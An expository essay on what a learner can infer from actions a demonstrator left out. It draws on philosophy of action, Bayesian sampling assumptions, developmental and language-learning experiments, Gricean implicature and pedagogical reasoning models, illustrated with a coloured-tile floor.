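# What a Learner Should Infer from What a Demonstrator Did Not Show

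## What an omission is and the three things it can mean

Learning from demonstration means working out how to act by watching someone else act. Children learn to use toys this way, apprentices learn trades, and engineers have built methods that let robots do it too. Every demonstration leaves things out, and the learner has to decide what, if anything, the omissions mean. Suppose a woman crosses a floor of coloured tiles to reach a yellow one on the far side. Most of the tiles are white, but there are orange, purple and cyan ones along the way. She crosses ten times, walking over white and orange tiles and never stepping on purple. Someone who has watched her now has to cross a similar floor and decide whether he may step on purple.

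The floor comes from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), a study of how people teach by demonstration. In that version, white is always safe and yellow is worth ten points. Orange, purple and cyan each deduct either nothing or two points, independently of one another, and the watcher can't tell which by looking. The watcher therefore has to choose among eight possible floors.

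The person crossing is the demonstrator, meaning any person or system whose behaviour a learner watches, whether or not it means to teach. A state is a situation the demonstrator can be in, here the tile underfoot, and an action is a move available from that state. A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions that the learner sees. A reward is a number that scores how good a state or action is for the demonstrator's task. In this example, a yellow tile scores ten, a white tile zero and a tile of a penalised colour minus two. The learner has to infer these rewards from the demonstration.

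### Omission, inability and opportunity

An omission is an action or state that was available to the demonstrator but does not appear in the demonstration. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as available. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Act and Ability* (1963), held that an agent forbears to do something only if he can do it and does not, so nobody forbears to change the weather or to close a window that is already closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* presents this account, which combines inaction with ability, alongside a rival on which the agent must bring it about that she does not do the thing.

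Von Wright recognized that his definition is weak. In a stronger sense, an agent forbears only if he knows he could do the thing. A still stronger sense requires that he also decide not to do it, and the strongest that he also feel tempted. Under the weak definition, a walker who never noticed the purple tile and one who wanted to step on it but held back have both omitted stepping on it, but only the second walker's omission is much evidence of a rule.

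Inability and restraint can look the same from outside. In one of von Wright's examples, a man stands on the bank of a river too wide for him to swim, just as he would if he could swim it and chose not to. Some work in machine learning merges the two on purpose. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) counts any behaviour that is infeasible or prohibited for a system as a constraint. Its example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates above 4 m/s², because its engine cannot. Merging the two is harmless for predicting what that car will do next, but a learner with a more powerful engine needs to know which limit comes from the law and which from the engine.

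An action's absence is not informative just because the demonstrator could have performed it. If the only purple tile lies in a far corner, she could have walked to it on every crossing but had no reason to. From here on, an "opportunity" is an occasion on which she could have shown the action and had some reason to. (Von Wright uses the word more loosely, requiring only that the act be logically possible.) Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, treats the same problem in language learning. A child may never hear "she explained him the story" because English rules it out, because few situations call for it, or because speakers prefer "she explained the story to him", and the absence is the same in each case.

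### Does nothing, is worse, or is not allowed

Suppose purple was available and there was some reason to use it, but the demonstrator left it out. *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* (Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) lists what a child might infer in a parallel case, when an adult demonstrates one function of an unfamiliar toy. The child might infer that the toy has only that function, which is a conclusion about fact; that this is the best or most interesting way to play with it, which is a conclusion about preference; or that this is the only permissible way to play with it, which is a conclusion about a norm. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) defines a norm as a judgement that a behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, often only in a particular context. On the coloured floor, the corresponding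 conclusions are that purple leads nowhere, that it is a poor choice, and that a rule forbids it.

Shneidman and colleagues stress that a child can hold more than one of these interpretations at once. They also point out that her play does not show which she holds, because any of them could lead her to keep to the part the adult pressed.

The three conclusions can lead to different actions when circumstances change. Suppose the watcher is on a new floor where the only route to yellow crosses a single purple tile. If stepping on purple loses him two points, crossing still earns him eight, so he should cross. If a rule forbids purple, he should stay where he is despite the eight points. If purple merely led nowhere on the old floor, he has learned only about that floor and has to look again at this one.

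Evidence for one conclusion does not carry over to the others. Learning that a button does nothing is no reason to think that pressing it is forbidden. If anything, it is a reason to doubt it, since people seldom prohibit what has no effect. A sign that bans walking on the grass is poor evidence that the grass makes a bad path, since somebody probably put it up because people kept walking there. And a demonstrator's preference for the white tiles may be hers alone, with no bearing on what a learner with other tastes should do, let alone on what he is allowed to do.

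The same ambiguity appears in formal work. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer the constraints an expert followed from the expert's demonstrations, and notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. For example, a heavy enough penalty on purple leads to the same walks as a ban on purple. Most of these methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the learner already knows the rewards and only has to find the constraints, which is a large assumption when the learner is watching a stranger.

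### How far one omission should move a belief

The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.8 that purple is permitted is the same as odds of 4 to 1. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give the rule in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the learner believed before the observation, and the posterior odds are what he should believe after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Their example is Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun and is too small to see from Earth. Astronomers would not have seen it whether or not it existed, so the lack of sightings is no evidence either way.

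Zhao derives a simple form of the ratio for omissions. If purple is prohibited and the demonstrator obeys, the probability of seeing no purple steps is 1. If purple is permitted, it is the probability that she would have avoided purple anyway. Never seeing an action therefore multiplies the odds that it is permitted by the probability of never seeing it if it were permitted. If a permitted action would occur independently on each occasion with known probability θ, n omissions multiply the odds by (1 − θ)ⁿ.

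A learner starts with a probability of 0.8 that purple is permitted, or odds of 4 to 1, and watches ten crossings without a purple step. If the demonstrator would step on purple in 10% of crossings when it is permitted, the odds are multiplied by 0.9^10, or about 0.35. They fall from 4 to about 1.4, and the probability falls to 0.58. If the demonstrator would step on purple in half of all crossings when it is permitted, the factor is about 0.001, and the odds and the probability both fall to about 0.004.

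| Crossings without purple | Belief that purple is permitted, if it would appear on 10% of crossings | The same, if it would appear on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.33 | below 0.00001 |

Both learners saw the same ten crossings and differ only in how often they expected to see purple. Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) generalize this in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, arguing that the less probable an absence was, the more a learner should infer from it. The effect can reverse a ranking. In an example of Zhao's, one expression starts with a 0.9 chance of being permitted and an expected rate of 30%, and another starts with a 0.6 chance and a rate of 4%. After six omissions of each, the first expression is less likely to be permitted than the second.

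The expected rate is how often an opportunity arises multiplied by how often the demonstrator takes it. If a permitted action appears on 21% of occasions, she might have the opportunity on 35% of them and take it 60% of the time, or have it on 70% and take it 30% of the time. A learner can't distinguish these cases by counting appearances alone. He does better if he can see the opportunities, because an omission without one leaves his odds that the action is permitted unchanged, while an omission despite one multiplies those odds by 0.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

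Repetition is also weaker evidence than in the table when the learner does not know the rate. Suppose he thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so on average he expects purple half the time. If the ten crossings come from ten unrelated people, each with her own habits, his belief falls to 0.004 as before. If they all come from one person with one fixed habit, the factor is only 1/11 and his belief falls to 0.27, because a single habit, such as keeping to the left, could explain all ten crossings.

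A more serious difficulty is that a tile may go unused because it is useless rather than forbidden. The figure of 0.004 depends on the learner being sure that a permitted purple tile would get used. Suppose instead that his 0.8 is split evenly between purple being permitted and useful, with a 50% chance of appearing on each crossing, and its being permitted but pointless, and so never used. Ten omissions all but eliminate "permitted and useful", but they don't change the odds of "permitted and pointless" relative to "prohibited". His belief that purple is permitted falls to 0.67, and a thousand more crossings without purple would not push it below two thirds. The learner can conclude from such omissions that purple is probably either pointless or prohibited, but no number of them will establish that it is prohibited.

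### Four views of what the learner should conclude

To conclude anything more, the learner has to rely on what he knows about why the demonstrator acted, what she gave up by the omission, or a policy for cases where he has no evidence. Four views differ over which of these to trust.

- An unshown action is merely unshown. Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012), in *Learning from others*, imagine Tim, who loves squeaking and squeaks his toy; his doing so is no evidence about whether the toy has other effects he cares for less.
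- A teacher's omission is a message. If Tim sets out to teach someone how the toy works and shows only the squeak, Shafto and colleagues argue, the learner can conclude that there was nothing else to show, because a knowledgeable and helpful teacher would have shown it.
- A costly detour reveals a prohibition. A demonstrator who could have earned a higher reward by passing through some state, and did not, must have been under a constraint, as Scobee and Sastry summarise the reasoning behind earlier work.
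- A default rule settles the unshown. Olson and colleagues point out that where nobody has said anything about an act, a system still has to treat it as permitted or as forbidden, and that the sensible default differs between sitting down and passing on someone's private information.

The factor in the odds rule is at or near 1 on the view that an unshown action is merely unshown. It is small on the teaching view, because a teacher had a duty to mention purple, and on the detour view, because a walker had something to gain from using it. The two views also support different conclusions. A teacher's silence about purple is compatible with its being useless, inferior or forbidden, whereas a detour that lost the walker points is hard to reconcile with purple being harmless and useful, and defenders of the detour view read it as a sign of a limit. The default rule supplies a verdict when the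 factor is 1 and leaves the factor itself unchanged.

Three versions of the crossing show where the views differ. If the purple tile is in a far corner and the demonstrator crosses alone, unaware that anyone is watching, only the default rule gives the learner a basis for a conclusion about purple. If the tile stays in the corner but she tells the learner that she will show him how to cross, then on the teaching view her not stepping on purple becomes evidence. If she is crossing alone again, but purple lies directly between her and the goal and she walks the long way round, then her detour is evidence on the detour view. Someone who holds that unshown actions are merely unshown has to explain why she took the extra steps.

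## The view that an unshown action is merely unshown

The case for reading nothing into an omission is that any demonstration leaves out many actions. In ten crossings of the coloured floor, the demonstrator never stepped on purple, but she also never hopped, walked backwards or stopped to tie a shoe. A learner who took every missing action to be forbidden would have to repeat her exact steps.

Most of these omissions have innocent causes. Often no occasion arose, or she took the same route in all ten crossings out of habit, perhaps because she likes it better than an equally good one. Or she may never have learned that purple is safe, in which case her avoiding it reflects what she knows rather than what the floor is like. The crossings are incidental evidence, meaning behaviour that the demonstrator produced for her own ends and the learner happened to observe. She was trying to reach yellow,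 so she had no reason to try every tile she was allowed to use.

Acceptable behaviour sometimes goes unshown. Zhao examined recorded speech from eleven English-speaking families for nouns such as "cake", which can occur with or without "a" or "the". Zhao grouped the adults' nouns by family, word, number and grammatical role, and 195 of the 805 groups contained no articles. If every family had used articles at the same rate, about 170 groups would have lacked them by chance. The excess is small, but it suggests that a child could go a long time without hearing a phrase simply because her family seldom uses it.

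### Weak sampling

The inferences a learner can draw from examples depend on how he thinks they were chosen. *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) calls this belief his sampling assumption. It enters Bayes' rule through the likelihood ratio. The view that an unshown action is merely unshown corresponds to weak sampling, in which examples arise independently of the rule the learner is trying to find.

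Suppose a floor has twelve tiles, three of them white. A watcher considers two rules, a narrow one that permits only the white tiles and a wide one that permits all twelve. He thinks the wide rule is four times as probable as the narrow one, so he gives a probability of 0.80 to the other nine tiles being permitted. Someone then picks a tile at random three times, and each time the floor's owner says whether that tile is permitted. All three picks happen to be white, and the owner says yes each time. The owner would give these answers under either rule, and the rule doesn't affect which tiles are picked, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the watcher's probability stays at 0.80.

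A learner who assumes weak sampling still revises some beliefs. Navarro, Dry and Lee explain in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012) that he eliminates any hypothesis that conflicts with an example and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. In their illustration, a learner considers ten candidate bands of latitude for the tropics and hears that Singapore and Cairns are tropical. Five of the bands contain both cities, and four of those five also contain Brisbane, so he gives Brisbane an 80% chance of being tropical. He reaches that figure by eliminating the other five bands, and the fact that nobody mentioned Brisbane does not affect it.

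### Strong sampling and the size principle

Suppose instead that the lot falls only on permitted tiles. This is strong sampling, in which the examples come from the items of which the rule is true. If every such item is equally likely to come up, a rule that covers k items gives each of them a probability of 1/k, and n independent examples have a probability of

(1/k)ⁿ

Three white tiles have a probability of 1/27 under the narrow rule, which covers three tiles, and 1/1,728 under the wide rule, which covers twelve. The examples are therefore 64 times as probable under the narrow rule. The watcher's odds of 4 to 1 for the wide rule become 16 to 1 against it, and his belief that the other nine tiles are permitted falls from 0.80 to 0.06. Psychologists call this the size principle. Among rules that fit the examples, those that cover less become more probable relative to those that cover more,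 and this advantage multiplies with each further example.

The size principle amounts to counting omissions. If all twelve tiles were permitted, each pick had a 75% chance of landing on a tile that was not white. All three picks were white, and the chance of that is 0.25³, or 1/64. The odds rule gives the same figure for three omissions of something expected 75% of the time. The unshown tiles lost most of their credibility even though nobody was teaching. Defenders of the view therefore need more than the fact that the demonstrator is not a teacher; they also need a reason to think that her behaviour was not a fair draw from what she was allowed to do.

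Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is from four glasses: two of Victoria Bitter, one of Tooheys New and one of Coopers Pale Ale, all at about 4.5% alcohol. If these were independent draws from the world's beers, they would be strong evidence that beer always has between 4% and 5% alcohol. But the second glass repeats the first, and all three brands are Australian and sold in similar pubs, so a Belgian beer at 8.5% should not be very surprising.

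To handle such cases, Navarro and colleagues propose a mixture of the two assumptions, in which each example has some probability of being a fair draw and otherwise carries no information. If the watcher on the twelve-tile floor gives each white tile a one-in-three chance of being a fair draw, three white tiles favour the narrow rule by only 8 to 1 under this formula. In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people generalized as though they assumed some such mixture, but that individuals differed greatly in how much weight they gave each assumption.

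### When learners know who chose the examples

If people make sampling assumptions, they should draw different conclusions from the same examples when those examples were chosen in different ways. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this in 2007 with made-up words, such as "wug", and objects that fell into broad kinds and narrower kinds within them. Every learner ended up with three labelled examples of one narrow kind, such as three blue circles. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the teacher picked one, the learner picked two more, and the teacher confirmed that those were wugs too. A learner in the second condition can easily explain why he saw no other kind of wug, since he didn't ask about any.

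Adults and children both extended the word more narrowly when the teacher had done the choosing. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), put the difference at 1.49 standard deviations for the 14 adults and 1.21 for the 24 children. Those samples are tiny, and the 95% interval for the adults runs from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank therefore ran the adult study five more times, with 803 people in total after excluding about a third of those recruited. The difference went in the same direction every time but was statistically significant only twice. Pooling all seven results gave 0.53, about a third of the original adult estimate, so the effect seems to be real and of ordinary size.

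It may also fail when examples arrive one at a time, as the actions in a demonstration usually do. Xu and Tenenbaum made a related prediction, that people narrow a word's meaning more after several similar examples than after one. Lewis and Frank report that this prediction failed when Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) showed the examples in sequence instead of all together. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, adults who met a word in separate situations, each with a dalmatian, leaned towards the broader meaning, and raising the number of dalmatians from three to five made no difference.

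### Infants and the yellow ball

Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, looked for the same sensitivity in infants of about 15 months. Each infant saw 16 balls in a box with a clear front. In some conditions 12 of the balls were blue and 4 yellow, and in others the numbers were reversed. The experimenter took out three blue balls one at a time and squeezed each so that it squeaked. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it, as an infant expecting a noise would.

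Three blue balls are what a blind grab into the mostly blue box would tend to produce, so they leave the yellow ones an open question. From the mostly yellow box they would be a fluke, unless the experimenter was picking out balls that squeak and yellow ones don't. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box, and α the infant's prior probability that she is selecting squeaky balls and not grabbing blindly. If all the balls squeak, n blue balls in a row have probability βⁿ whichever she is doing. If only the blue ones squeak, the probability is 1 when she is selecting and βⁿ when she is not. The likelihood ratio for "all squeak" against "only blue squeak" is then

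L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

Setting α to 0 gives weak sampling, and L is 1 whatever comes out of the box. Setting α to 1 gives strong sampling and L = βⁿ, which is 1/64 for three blue balls from the mostly yellow box, as on the twelve-tile floor. Gweon and colleagues set α to one half when the experimenter's manner gave no clue to how the balls were chosen.

| Box and draw | Likelihood ratio for "all squeak" | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
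|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue, three blue balls | 0.59 | 80% |
| Mostly yellow, one blue ball | 0.40 | 82% |
| Mostly yellow, two blue balls | 0.12 | 47% |
| Mostly yellow, three blue balls | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| Mostly yellow, three blue balls shaken out of the box | 1.00 | 76% |
| Mostly blue, three blue balls picked with evident care | 0.42 | 73% |

The most informative comparison is the shaken box. The same three balls came out of the same box, but the infants could see that the experimenter had not chosen them, and they again squeezed. Longer exposure to blue balls does not explain the pattern either, because infants who watched her squeeze a single blue ball six times still squeezed the yellow one 82% of the time. Weak sampling predicts no differences between the conditions, and its predictions did not correlate with the average number of squeezes (−0.07). The correlation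 was 0.97 with α at one half and 0.92 under strong sampling.

Davis and Marcus object, in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, that more than 7,560 different Bayesian models of the task would have been equally reasonable. That is a good reason not to make much of the 0.97, but it does not affect the difference between reaching into the box and shaking it, which does not depend on a model. A more serious limitation, for the question of whether an unshown action is informative without teaching, is that the experimenter said "Look!" before each squeeze. Gweon and colleagues accept that infants may have taken her to be teaching. The infants were also learning what yellow balls do, and nothing in the task concerned whether squeezing them was allowed.

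### Selection by a machine

A study in which an imaginary robot selected the examples gives better evidence that a missing example can be informative without a teacher. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) asked 225 adults to search for a valuable substance, plaxium, on a distant planet. Everyone saw the same small rocks, all of which contained it. One group learned that the robot's claw was too small to pick up anything larger. The other learned that the robot had collected the first rocks to test positive on a plaxium-sensitive camera, so a large rock could have turned up if large rocks contained plaxium. After two rocks, the groups made similar predictions about large ones. After six and after twelve, the camera group thought large rocks were less likely to contain plaxium than the claw group did.

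An earlier experiment in the series shows that missing examples can be nearly as informative as explicit counterexamples. The researchers told 100 students about a blood property found in small birds, then showed some of them five other animals that lacked it. Students who believed that the original sample had been limited to small birds sharply narrowed their predictions after seeing these animals. Those who believed that it had been open to any animal with the property changed their predictions much less, apparently because they had already inferred from the absence of other animals that those animals lacked the property.

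People accounted less precisely for how common the missing items were. If large rocks are rare on the planet, the camera would seldom have come across one, so their absence is weaker evidence and the two groups should differ less. In an experiment with 789 people, Hayes and colleagues found no clear sign of such a narrowing, although they conclude from the series as a whole that base rates do moderate the effect. Adults seem to grasp readily that a small claw cannot lift a large rock, but they are less reliable when an opportunity is merely infrequent.

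### Expressions that nobody uses

Children face the problem on a large scale when they learn to talk, because adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong. When a child never hears an expression, researchers call its absence indirect negative evidence. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults a small artificial language in which one verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in a second order that some other verbs allowed. One group heard the grammatical sentences from an adult speaker of the language and the ungrammatical ones from a child. The other group was quizzed on the same sentences, guessing whether each was grammatical before being told the answer. Most people in the first group judged the missing combination ungrammatical, and most in the second judged it grammatical. An omission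 is better evidence when it comes from a speaker, who has had chances to use the construction, than from a quiz-setter, who may leave out grammatical sentences for any reason.

How much chance a speaker had to use a particular form depends on what she was trying to say. In Zhao's model, a sentence may be missing because the grammar rules it out (permission), because few situations call for it (opportunity), or because speakers prefer another wording (form choice). Only permission is a matter of rules, so the innocent explanations all fall under the other two. Hearing someone say "she explained the story to him" removes the doubt about opportunity, because the speaker plainly had that meaning to express and did not say "she explained him the story". Learning a restriction by repeatedly hearing a rival form in place of the missing one is called statistical preemption. The alternative account,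 entrenchment, is that learners grow wary of a new use just from hearing the word often in its familiar uses, whatever meaning those uses express.

Samara and colleagues ran five artificial-language experiments, four with adults and one with children, which Zhao reanalysed. In each experiment, two groups heard the same sentences equally often. The two constructions described the same kind of event for one group, and so competed, but described different kinds for the other. Learners rated familiar words in a construction where they had never heard them, and brand-new words in the same construction. Zhao measured how much lower the familiar words were rated. On a five-point scale, this gap was 0.85 points larger when the constructions competed (95% interval 0.63 to 1.07), and it was larger in all five experiments. Learners therefore inferred more from the same absence when they could see that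 speakers had had a use for the missing form.

### Sixteen omissions in one place or in many

Form choice can still explain an omission, since a speaker may prefer the rival form. The learner's best protection is to watch different people, who are less likely than one person to share a single habit, as with the ten crossings. Zhao proves more generally that dividing a fixed number of omissions among more contexts strengthens the evidence against permission, as long as habits persist within a context and vary independently between contexts. In Zhao's example, where the learner does not know how often each context uses the form, the probability of sixteen omissions of a permitted form is 0.234 in one context, 0.071 over four and 0.028 over sixteen. If the learner also suspects that the form may be rare everywhere, the gain is smaller, with probabilities of 0.379, 0.250 and 0.200, because a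 tendency shared by all the contexts can still account for all the omissions. Navarro and colleagues note that Europeans who had seen only white swans were in this position. They had made many observations, but none in Australia, where the black swans were.

What the learner knows about related behaviour can matter even more. Zhao considers learners who start with a belief of 0.80 and meet the same sixteen omissions, four in each of four contexts. Each has already checked twelve times for related expressions that are known to be permitted. A learner who never found them in use has little reason to expect the target expression, so the omissions lower his belief only to 0.695. His belief falls to 0.265 if he found them three times, and to 0.040 if he found them six times. Seeing how often the relevant meaning comes up has a similar but weaker effect. If speakers choose the form 60% of the time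 when they have that meaning to express, the corresponding beliefs are 0.728, 0.418 and 0.136.

These calculations describe an ideal learner, and Zhao proposes experiments to test them on people but does not report any. The two experiments in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* give the general idea some support. Hsu, Horng and colleagues varied how much people should have expected an absence, and asked them to decide whether an event was possible but had not happened yet or never happened at all. People treated the less expected absences as stronger evidence that the event never happened.

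A defender of the view can accept all of this and still believe that most unshown actions are merely unshown, but she has to give up the claim that an omission is uninformative whenever nobody is teaching. An omission is informative in proportion to how many opportunities the demonstrator had to take the action, so the disagreement is now about how many there were. Ten crossings with purple in a far corner contain no such opportunities. If purple lay on an equally good route, ten crossings may contain ten opportunities, or only one if the demonstrator settled on her path the first time and never reconsidered it.

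## The view that a teacher's omission is a message

Opportunities to show something are easier to count when the demonstrator is teaching. If she has set out to show how a toy works, every function she leaves out is a missed opportunity. Philosophers of language first worked out this reasoning for speech, where the omissions are things a speaker could have said but did not.

### From "some" to "not all"

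In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice observes that people who talk to each other usually share some purpose, so they expect one another to contribute what that purpose requires at each point. He calls this expectation the cooperative principle. Under its maxims, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), keep to what is relevant (relation), and be clear and brief (manner). The first maxim of quantity, to be as informative as the purpose requires, matters most for omissions.

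When a remark seems unhelpful, the listener looks for a belief the speaker might hold that would make it cooperative after all. Grice called what a speaker conveys this way an implicature. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil applying for a job in philosophy, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The teacher knows the pupil's work, knows the reader wants to hear about it, and chose to write. The reader therefore concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy, although the letter contains no criticism.

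A simpler case is John Stuart Mill's, from 1865, which Geurts, in *Quantity Implicatures*, quotes. Someone tells a parent, "I saw some of your children to-day", and the parent infers that she did not see them all. Her sentence would be true even if she had seen every one, so the inference rests on what she left unsaid. It runs as follows:

1. She said that she saw some of the children.
2. She could have said "all", which is just as short, more informative and of equal interest to a parent.
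3. A cooperative speaker who believed that she had seen them all would have said so.
4. So she does not believe that she saw them all.
5. She knows whether the children she saw were all of them.
6. So she believes that she did not see them all.

The first four steps show only that she lacks a belief. The fifth, which Degen and Tanenhaus (2014) call the competence assumption, lets us conclude that she believes some child was missing. Mill had already noticed that the inference fails without this assumption.

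A demonstration is more like a list than like the word "some". Geurts imagines someone who wants to know who is coming to a meeting and is told "Albinoni, Boccherini, and Corelli". The listener infers that nobody else is coming. He can't have inferred this by replacing a word in the answer with a stronger one of about the same length, because no such word exists. On Geurts's account, he considers whether the speaker might believe that more people are coming, and decides that she would have mentioned them. A learner who has watched a teacher press one button can reason the same way about the other buttons.

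Grice thought that his maxims had counterparts outside conversation. A man who is mending a car and needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. A stranded driver may hope that a stranger will stop, but his expectations become stronger and more specific once the stranger is tinkering under the bonnet. A demonstrator who announces a lesson raises the learner's expectations in much the same way.

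*Knowing what he could have shown* (Gweon and Asaba, 2015) compares demonstration with speech. A gym trainer shows a client how to weigh herself on a new device that has many other functions, and she concludes that it is just an expensive scale. He then tells her that some of the treadmills are broken, when all of them are. Both the demonstration and the statement are accurate, but they mislead her because she assumes that he would have shown her any other functions and told her if all the treadmills were broken.

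### Four conditions

These inferences assume that the speaker or teacher knows the facts, wants to help, considers the matter relevant, and could easily have added the missing part. If any of these assumptions is false, that alone explains the omission, and the learner has no reason to look for a message.

Ignorance is the most familiar explanation. In another of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". He needs the town, so he concludes that the speaker doesn't know it. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, measured how far such ignorance weakens an implicature. They told 50 adults about people such as Laura, who has received three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. Laura reports how many of the letters she has looked at, and adds that some of the letters have cheques inside.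 Participants then divided $100 among the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, their bets on two did not significantly exceed their bets on three. (This analysis left out people who doubted that Laura knew as much, or as little, as the story suggested, and they made up over a third of the sample when she had seen only some of the letters.)

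A second experiment showed that a speaker's ignorance can cancel part of an implicature. When Laura had looked at two of three letters and said that one of the two contained a cheque, participants bet less on three cheques than on one, but not significantly less on two than on one. Her omission was evidence only about the letters she had opened, and the third might contain another cheque. Likewise, if a demonstrator has tried two of a toy's three buttons and shows a child one of them, the child can discount the other button the demonstrator tried but should remain uncertain about the third.

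A speaker may also be unwilling to help. Grice notes that she can refuse openly, by saying that her lips are sealed, or quietly withhold something, which is likely to mislead. A magician, for example, leaves out the step that makes the trick work. A spectator who knows he is watching a magician infers nothing from the omission, but one who mistakes the trick for a lesson will confidently and wrongly conclude that he has seen every step that matters.

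Relevance depends on what the lesson is about. Grice says that someone mixing a cake doesn't expect a helper to hand him a good book, or even an oven cloth, which he will need later. A teacher who offers to show a learner how to cross the coloured floor can do so without stepping on every safe tile. If she had offered to show him which tiles were safe, her leaving out purple would be much stronger evidence that purple is unsafe. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that a teacher may also leave out functions that she expects to bore her pupil, or choose her demonstration to suit what he already believes. An onlooker can therefore treat the lesson as meant for him only if his interests and prior beliefs are similar to the pupil's.

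The last condition is that the teacher could easily have shown more. Saying "all" takes no more effort than saying "some", but demonstrating another function takes time and may use something up, such as the only flare in the box. A teacher who has to stop early could not have shown the rest, and Bonawitz and colleagues argue that her pupil then can't tell whether there was more to come. Listeners do seem to consider what a message requires of the speaker. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviews experiments in which listeners adjusted their interpretations when some messages cost the speaker more money or took longer to type on an on-screen keyboard.

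The learner has to be able to think of what the teacher could have shown. Gweon and Asaba found that four- and five-year-olds rated a teacher lower for leaving out functions only if they had first watched a teacher who left out nothing. A teacher who sees that an omission may mislead can cancel the implicature by adding that there are other ways to use the toy, just as a speaker can by saying "I saw some of your children, in fact all of them".

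### The pedagogical sampling equations

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) turns this reasoning into two equations. The first describes a teacher who picks data that will raise the learner's belief in the truth. The second describes a learner who knows this and updates by Bayes' rule.

P_T(d | h) ∝ [P_L(h | d)]^α

P_L(h | d) = P_T(d | h) P(h) / Σ P_T(d | h′) P(h′)

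- h is a hypothesis about what the teacher is teaching, such as "the toy does only one thing". The sum runs over h′, which stands for each hypothesis that the learner is considering, including h.
- d is the data, here the demonstration that the teacher gives.
- P(h) is the learner's prior probability for h.
- P_L(h | d) is the learner's probability for h after seeing d.
- P_T(d | h) is the probability that a teacher who knows h to be true will show d. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities of all the demonstrations she could truthfully give under h have to add up to 1.
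- α is how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful demonstration. At 0 she picks at random among those that are true of h, and as α grows she comes to pick only the best. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout.

Each equation contains the other's result, because the teacher and the learner have to predict each other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who reads nothing into the teacher's choice, work out what a teacher would show him, work out what a cleverer learner would infer from that teacher, and repeat until the answers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through these steps in their heads.

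Suppose a toy has a function A, a squeak, and may also have a function B, a light. The learner gives a probability of one half to the toy having B. The teacher shows him only A. If the toy also has B, she could have shown him both.

A literal learner takes the demonstration as proof only that A works. A works on either toy, so his probability for "only A" stays at 0.50. If he had seen both functions, he would have been certain of "A and B".

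Now consider a teacher who expects a literal learner. If her toy does only A, she can show only A, so she does so with probability 1. If it does both, showing A alone would leave him with a belief of 0.50 in the truth, and showing both would raise that belief to 1. With α at 1, she chooses between the two demonstrations in the ratio 0.50 to 1, and so shows A alone one time in three. A learner who knows this calculates

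P("only A" | A shown) = (1 × 0.50) / (1 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 0.50) = 0.75

In the second round, the teacher expects this more sophisticated learner. If her toy does both and she shows A alone, his belief in the truth will be only 0.25. The ratio is now 0.25 to 1, so she shows A alone one time in five, and the learner calculates

P("only A" | A shown) = (1 × 0.50) / (1 × 0.50 + 1/5 × 0.50) = 0.83

The probability rises to 0.875 after a third round and 0.95 after a tenth, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. The omission multiplies the odds that B exists by 1/3 after one round and by 1/5 after two.

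Part of the rise in the learner's belief in "only A" does not depend on the teacher's helpfulness. If α were 0, a teacher whose toy did both would be equally likely to give either demonstration, and the learner's belief would still rise to 0.67 by the size principle. The teacher's helpfulness accounts for the rest of the rise, to 0.75.

Each of the four conditions affects the chance that she would show only A if the toy also did B. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) represents cost by halving the weight of a demonstration for each additional example it contains. The table applies that penalty and the other conditions to one round of reasoning about the toy.

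| What the learner believes about the teacher | Chance that she would show only A if the toy also did B | His belief in "only A" |
|---|---|---|
| She would know about B and could easily show it | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| She would know about B, but a second example halves the weight | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| There is an even chance that she never found B | 2/3 | 0.60 |
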